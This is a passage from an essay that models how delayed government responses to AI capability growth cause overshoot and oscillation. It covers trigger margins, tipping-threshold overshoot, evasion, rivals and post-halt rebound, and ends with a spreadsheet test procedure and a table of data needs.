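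Suppose that the first peak had a 36 per cent chance of triggering a catastrophe, as in the table for k = 2 and a one-year delay, and that half of all triggered catastrophes occur within two years. If two years pass without a catastrophe, the chance that one is still coming falls to 22 per cent, and after four years it falls to 12 per cent. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, likewise treat survival as favourable evidence about where an unknown tipping point lies.

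This kind of learning can produce a pattern that looks like oscillation. Liski and Salanié show that if restraint would reduce the damage from a catastrophe already under way, the best plan may begin with severe restrictions. As quiet years pass, the planner relaxes them and may eventually allow more activity than before. They also find that if restraint would do little to reduce the damage, a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably coming becomes less cautious and takes the benefits of growth while they last.

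Passing a threshold briefly can also be harmless. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, studied systems that collapse because a reinforcing loop runs away. If the pressure on such a system rises past the threshold and then falls again, the system survives as long as

maximum excess × (time above the threshold)²

stays below a constant that depends on the system. Halving the time above the threshold therefore permits four times the excess. In their model of the Indian monsoon, the monsoon survived an excess of 0.02 in the share of sunlight reflected back to space that lasted 11 units of time. It shut down after an excess of 0.03 that lasted 13.3 units.

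Under the on-off rule, the gap peaks at 2T above the trigger and stays above the trigger for 3T. If the threshold is at the trigger, the product in the law is 18T³, so halving the delay reduces the product to one eighth. The exact boundary also depends on the shape of the overshoot, as *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to cases where a slow system pushes a faster one past its threshold.

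The constant is small for systems that react quickly. Public trust might take years to collapse, so it could survive a few months of excess, but a computer network that fails within hours probably could not. The law also holds only if the excess is small and the pressure changes slowly compared with the system. It does not apply where a single event, such as the theft of a dangerous model, does the damage.

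The monthly chance of catastrophe may rise in proportion to the gap, with no sharp danger level. In that case, a gap that has settled at 1.33 doublings above the trigger carries 2.5 times the monthly risk at the trigger. The on-off cycle averages 1.7 times, because it spends much of its time at lower levels. Swings add some risk, since a steady gap with the same average as the on-off cycle (0.5 doublings) would carry 1.4 times the risk at the trigger. But the level around which a rule holds the gap can matter more than whether the gap swings.

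### Setting the trigger early

A government can lower the first peak without responding more sharply by setting the trigger below the level it wants to avoid. The natural margin is (g − s)T, the amount by which the gap widens during the delay, which is 2 doublings in the main example. With that margin, the gap under an on-off rule peaks exactly at the chosen limit. The proportional rule with k = 0.5 still passes the limit by 0.67 doublings, so it needs a margin of 2.67.

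An earlier trigger lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, so the swings get no worse. Suppose the government uses k = 0.5 but sets the trigger 0.83 doublings lower. The gap peaks at 1.83 above the original trigger and eventually settles at 0.5. Compared with the on-off rule, the first peak is lower, the long-run average is the same, and the swings eventually fade. The drawback is that capability stays 0.83 doublings lower than under k = 0.5 with the original trigger, a delay of about ten months at the long-run growth rate of one doubling a year.

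The margin may be too small if the estimates behind it are wrong. If capability grows by 4 doublings a year, the gap widens by 3 during the delay and exceeds the on-off rule's limit by one doubling. A delay of 18 months instead of 12 has the same effect. The main political difficulty with an early trigger is likely to be that people must accept restraint when no harm is visible. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), on robots controlled by general-purpose AI, recommends triggers that start the adjustment before disruption is entrenched and that regulators can revise. Revising the trigger is useful here because g, s and T will all change.

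*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* analyses a rule that slows a laboratory just enough to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling. If readings were immediate and exact, the rule would hold the gap at the trigger, with restraint at two-thirds. If readings are a year old, a rule that reacts this sharply becomes the on-off rule, and the gap swings between −1 and 2. A ceiling therefore depends on quick assessment more than a gentler rule does.

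### Choices that change the answer

In the basic equation, restraint limits only the growth of capability, not its level. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish a throttle, which slows an AI agent's drift towards a violation, from a rollback, which resets the system to an earlier state. Withdrawing AI systems from use is like a rollback. If full restraint also removed 3 doublings a year from the capability in use, the gap could fall by 4 doublings a year instead of 1. At k = 0.5 and a one-year delay, the first peak would drop from 2.67 to 2.33. But the gap would then fall to 2.6 doublings below the trigger, because withdrawals would continue long after the danger had passed. Adding a power to withdraw systems therefore requires a lower k or quicker readings.

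Moving computing power from capability to safety during a pause has a similar effect, because s then rises with restraint. In Gan's scenario, ordinary safety research halves the risk about 1.5 times a year. A pause that moves all research computing power to safety raises this to about 3.2 times a year. But if safety researchers need more advanced models to study, s might fall during a pause.

A fixed delay of one year causes more overshoot than a gradual response with the same average delay. At k = 0.5, the first peak is 2.67 with a fixed delay, 2.20 if restraint builds up through two equal lags, and 2.00 with a single lag, in which case the swings fade within a few years. Spreading the delay also allows a stronger response. At a mean delay of one year, k must stay below about 0.52 with a fixed delay but can reach 1.33 with two lags.

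If every halt expires after one year and the legislature needs another year to renew it, the gap rises by 2 doublings in each year without a halt and falls by 1 in each year with one. The gap grows without limit because halts are in force only half the time, and they would need to be in force two-thirds of the time to stop that growth. Rules can also last too long. *Dynamics of symmetric dynamical systems with delayed switching* (2008) studies on-off controls with a delay and separate thresholds for switching on and off. If a government lifts its halt only when the observed gap is half a doubling below the trigger, the peak stays at 2, the low point falls to −1.5, and the cycle lengthens to 5.25 years.

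**Evasion and rivals.** Firms may move work abroad, relabel it, or shift it to activities the rules don't cover. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated firms often redistribute risk this way instead of eliminating it. If a share e of capability growth escapes every rule, even full restraint stops only the remaining 1 − e. Regulators can then hold the gap only if e is below s/g, which is one-third here, no matter how quickly or strictly they act.

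A foreign rival is a large source of such growth. In Gan's simulations, a risk ceiling on the leading country backfires in the same way as the rule that delays AI research. It raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI falls from 75 to 65 per cent, so the ceiling would look beneficial in a model of that country alone.

If two regulators each respond with k = 0.5 and their restraints add up, the combined k is 1. The gap would settle under either rule alone, but it keeps oscillating under both. Each regulator could avoid this by subtracting the restraint that the other has already decided on.

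The model assumes that capability resumes growing at its old rate when restraint ends. But in Gan's model, the computing power that accumulates during a one-year halt doubles the speed of research. If g similarly rose from 3 to 6 after such a halt, the gap would widen by 5 doublings during the next one-year delay instead of 2. The second peak could then be higher than the first, in which case the first peak would not decide the outcome. Relaxing restraint gradually or also limiting computing power would reduce this rebound.

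Growth may also speed up as AI contributes to AI research. If g rose steadily from 3 to 6 during the first year after the trigger, the gap would reach 3.5 doublings before any restraint took effect.

### Testing the model

A spreadsheet with one row per week can run the basic version. Each row multiplies the gap from 52 rows earlier by k and limits the result to between 0 and 1 to get R, then adds one fifty-second of g(1 − R) − s to the present gap. Because of the delay, the calculation also needs a year of earlier readings to start from, which here are at or below the trigger. With k = 0.5, the peak should be within a few hundredths of 2.67.

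The following checks catch most errors, or show how far a result depends on the assumptions:

1. Set s to zero. If the gap ever falls, the program contains a mistake or some form of withdrawal.
2. Set the delay to zero. The gap should rise smoothly to (1 − s/g)/k without passing it.
3. Raise k slowly at a fixed delay. Small swings around the balance should stop dying out when gkT passes 1.57.
4. Average restraint over many cycles. It should be close to 1 − s/g whenever the gap stays within bounds.
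5. Halve the time step. A result that changes noticeably comes from the program and not from the equation.
6. Replace the pure delay with one, two and three lags that have the same mean.
7. Add random changes to g and errors to the readings, then run the model with and without the delay. Swings that appear in both versions are not evidence that delay causes them.
8. Let the errors affect both the measured gap and the choice of whom to restrain, since Itkin found that delay and error were independent in a design that kept these apart.
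9. Add evasion, a rival, faster growth after a halt and a link between restraint and s, one at a time and then together.
10. Record the first peak, the highest later peak, the time above the danger level and the size of the final swings separately. A single score would hide the conflict between a low first peak and stability.
11. Fit the model to one period and test it on a later one, against a simple rule such as "restraint stays as it is".

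Changing one parameter at a time can mislead, because the peak depends on products and differences of parameters. If g could be from 2 to 4 and s from 0.5 to 1.5, then g − s could be from 0.5 to 3.5. With a one-year delay, the lowest possible peak varies by a factor of seven, although g varies only by a factor of two. A better method is to draw all the parameters together from their plausible ranges, run the model thousands of times, and see which parameters separate the good outcomes from the bad.

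| Parameter | Data needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| g, capability growth | Repeated tests of the abilities that create a specific danger, such as breaking into networks | General test scores may grow at a different rate from the danger |
| s, growth of safeguards | Success rates of the same attacks against successive safeguards, with attackers given equal time and resources | Attackers improve as well, and some safeguards go untested |
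| T, delay | Dates on which people could first have seen a problem, recognised it, decided to act and put the measure into force | Companies disclose some of these dates late or never |
| k, strength of response | The measured gap before each decision, and how much growth the decision prevented | Few decisions exist, and each has several causes |
| Trigger | Published thresholds, and the levels at which people actually acted | The two may differ |
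| Danger level | Near misses, deliberate failure tests and expert estimates with ranges | Nobody can safely test it directly |
| e, evasion | Audits of computing power, and capability growth outside the rules | Hidden activity is missing from the data |
| Rate of withdrawal | How quickly users stop using a recalled system, and how many copies remain | Copies on private machines are hard to count |

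The data should cover one danger at a time. A government may respond to cyberattacks within weeks and to a loss of jobs over several years, and an average of the two delays would describe neither. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes pilot projects in particular sectors to test common reporting formats and indicators of delay. For this model, the most useful first step would be a dated record of incidents, including those that drew no response. Leaving those out would make T look too short and k too large.
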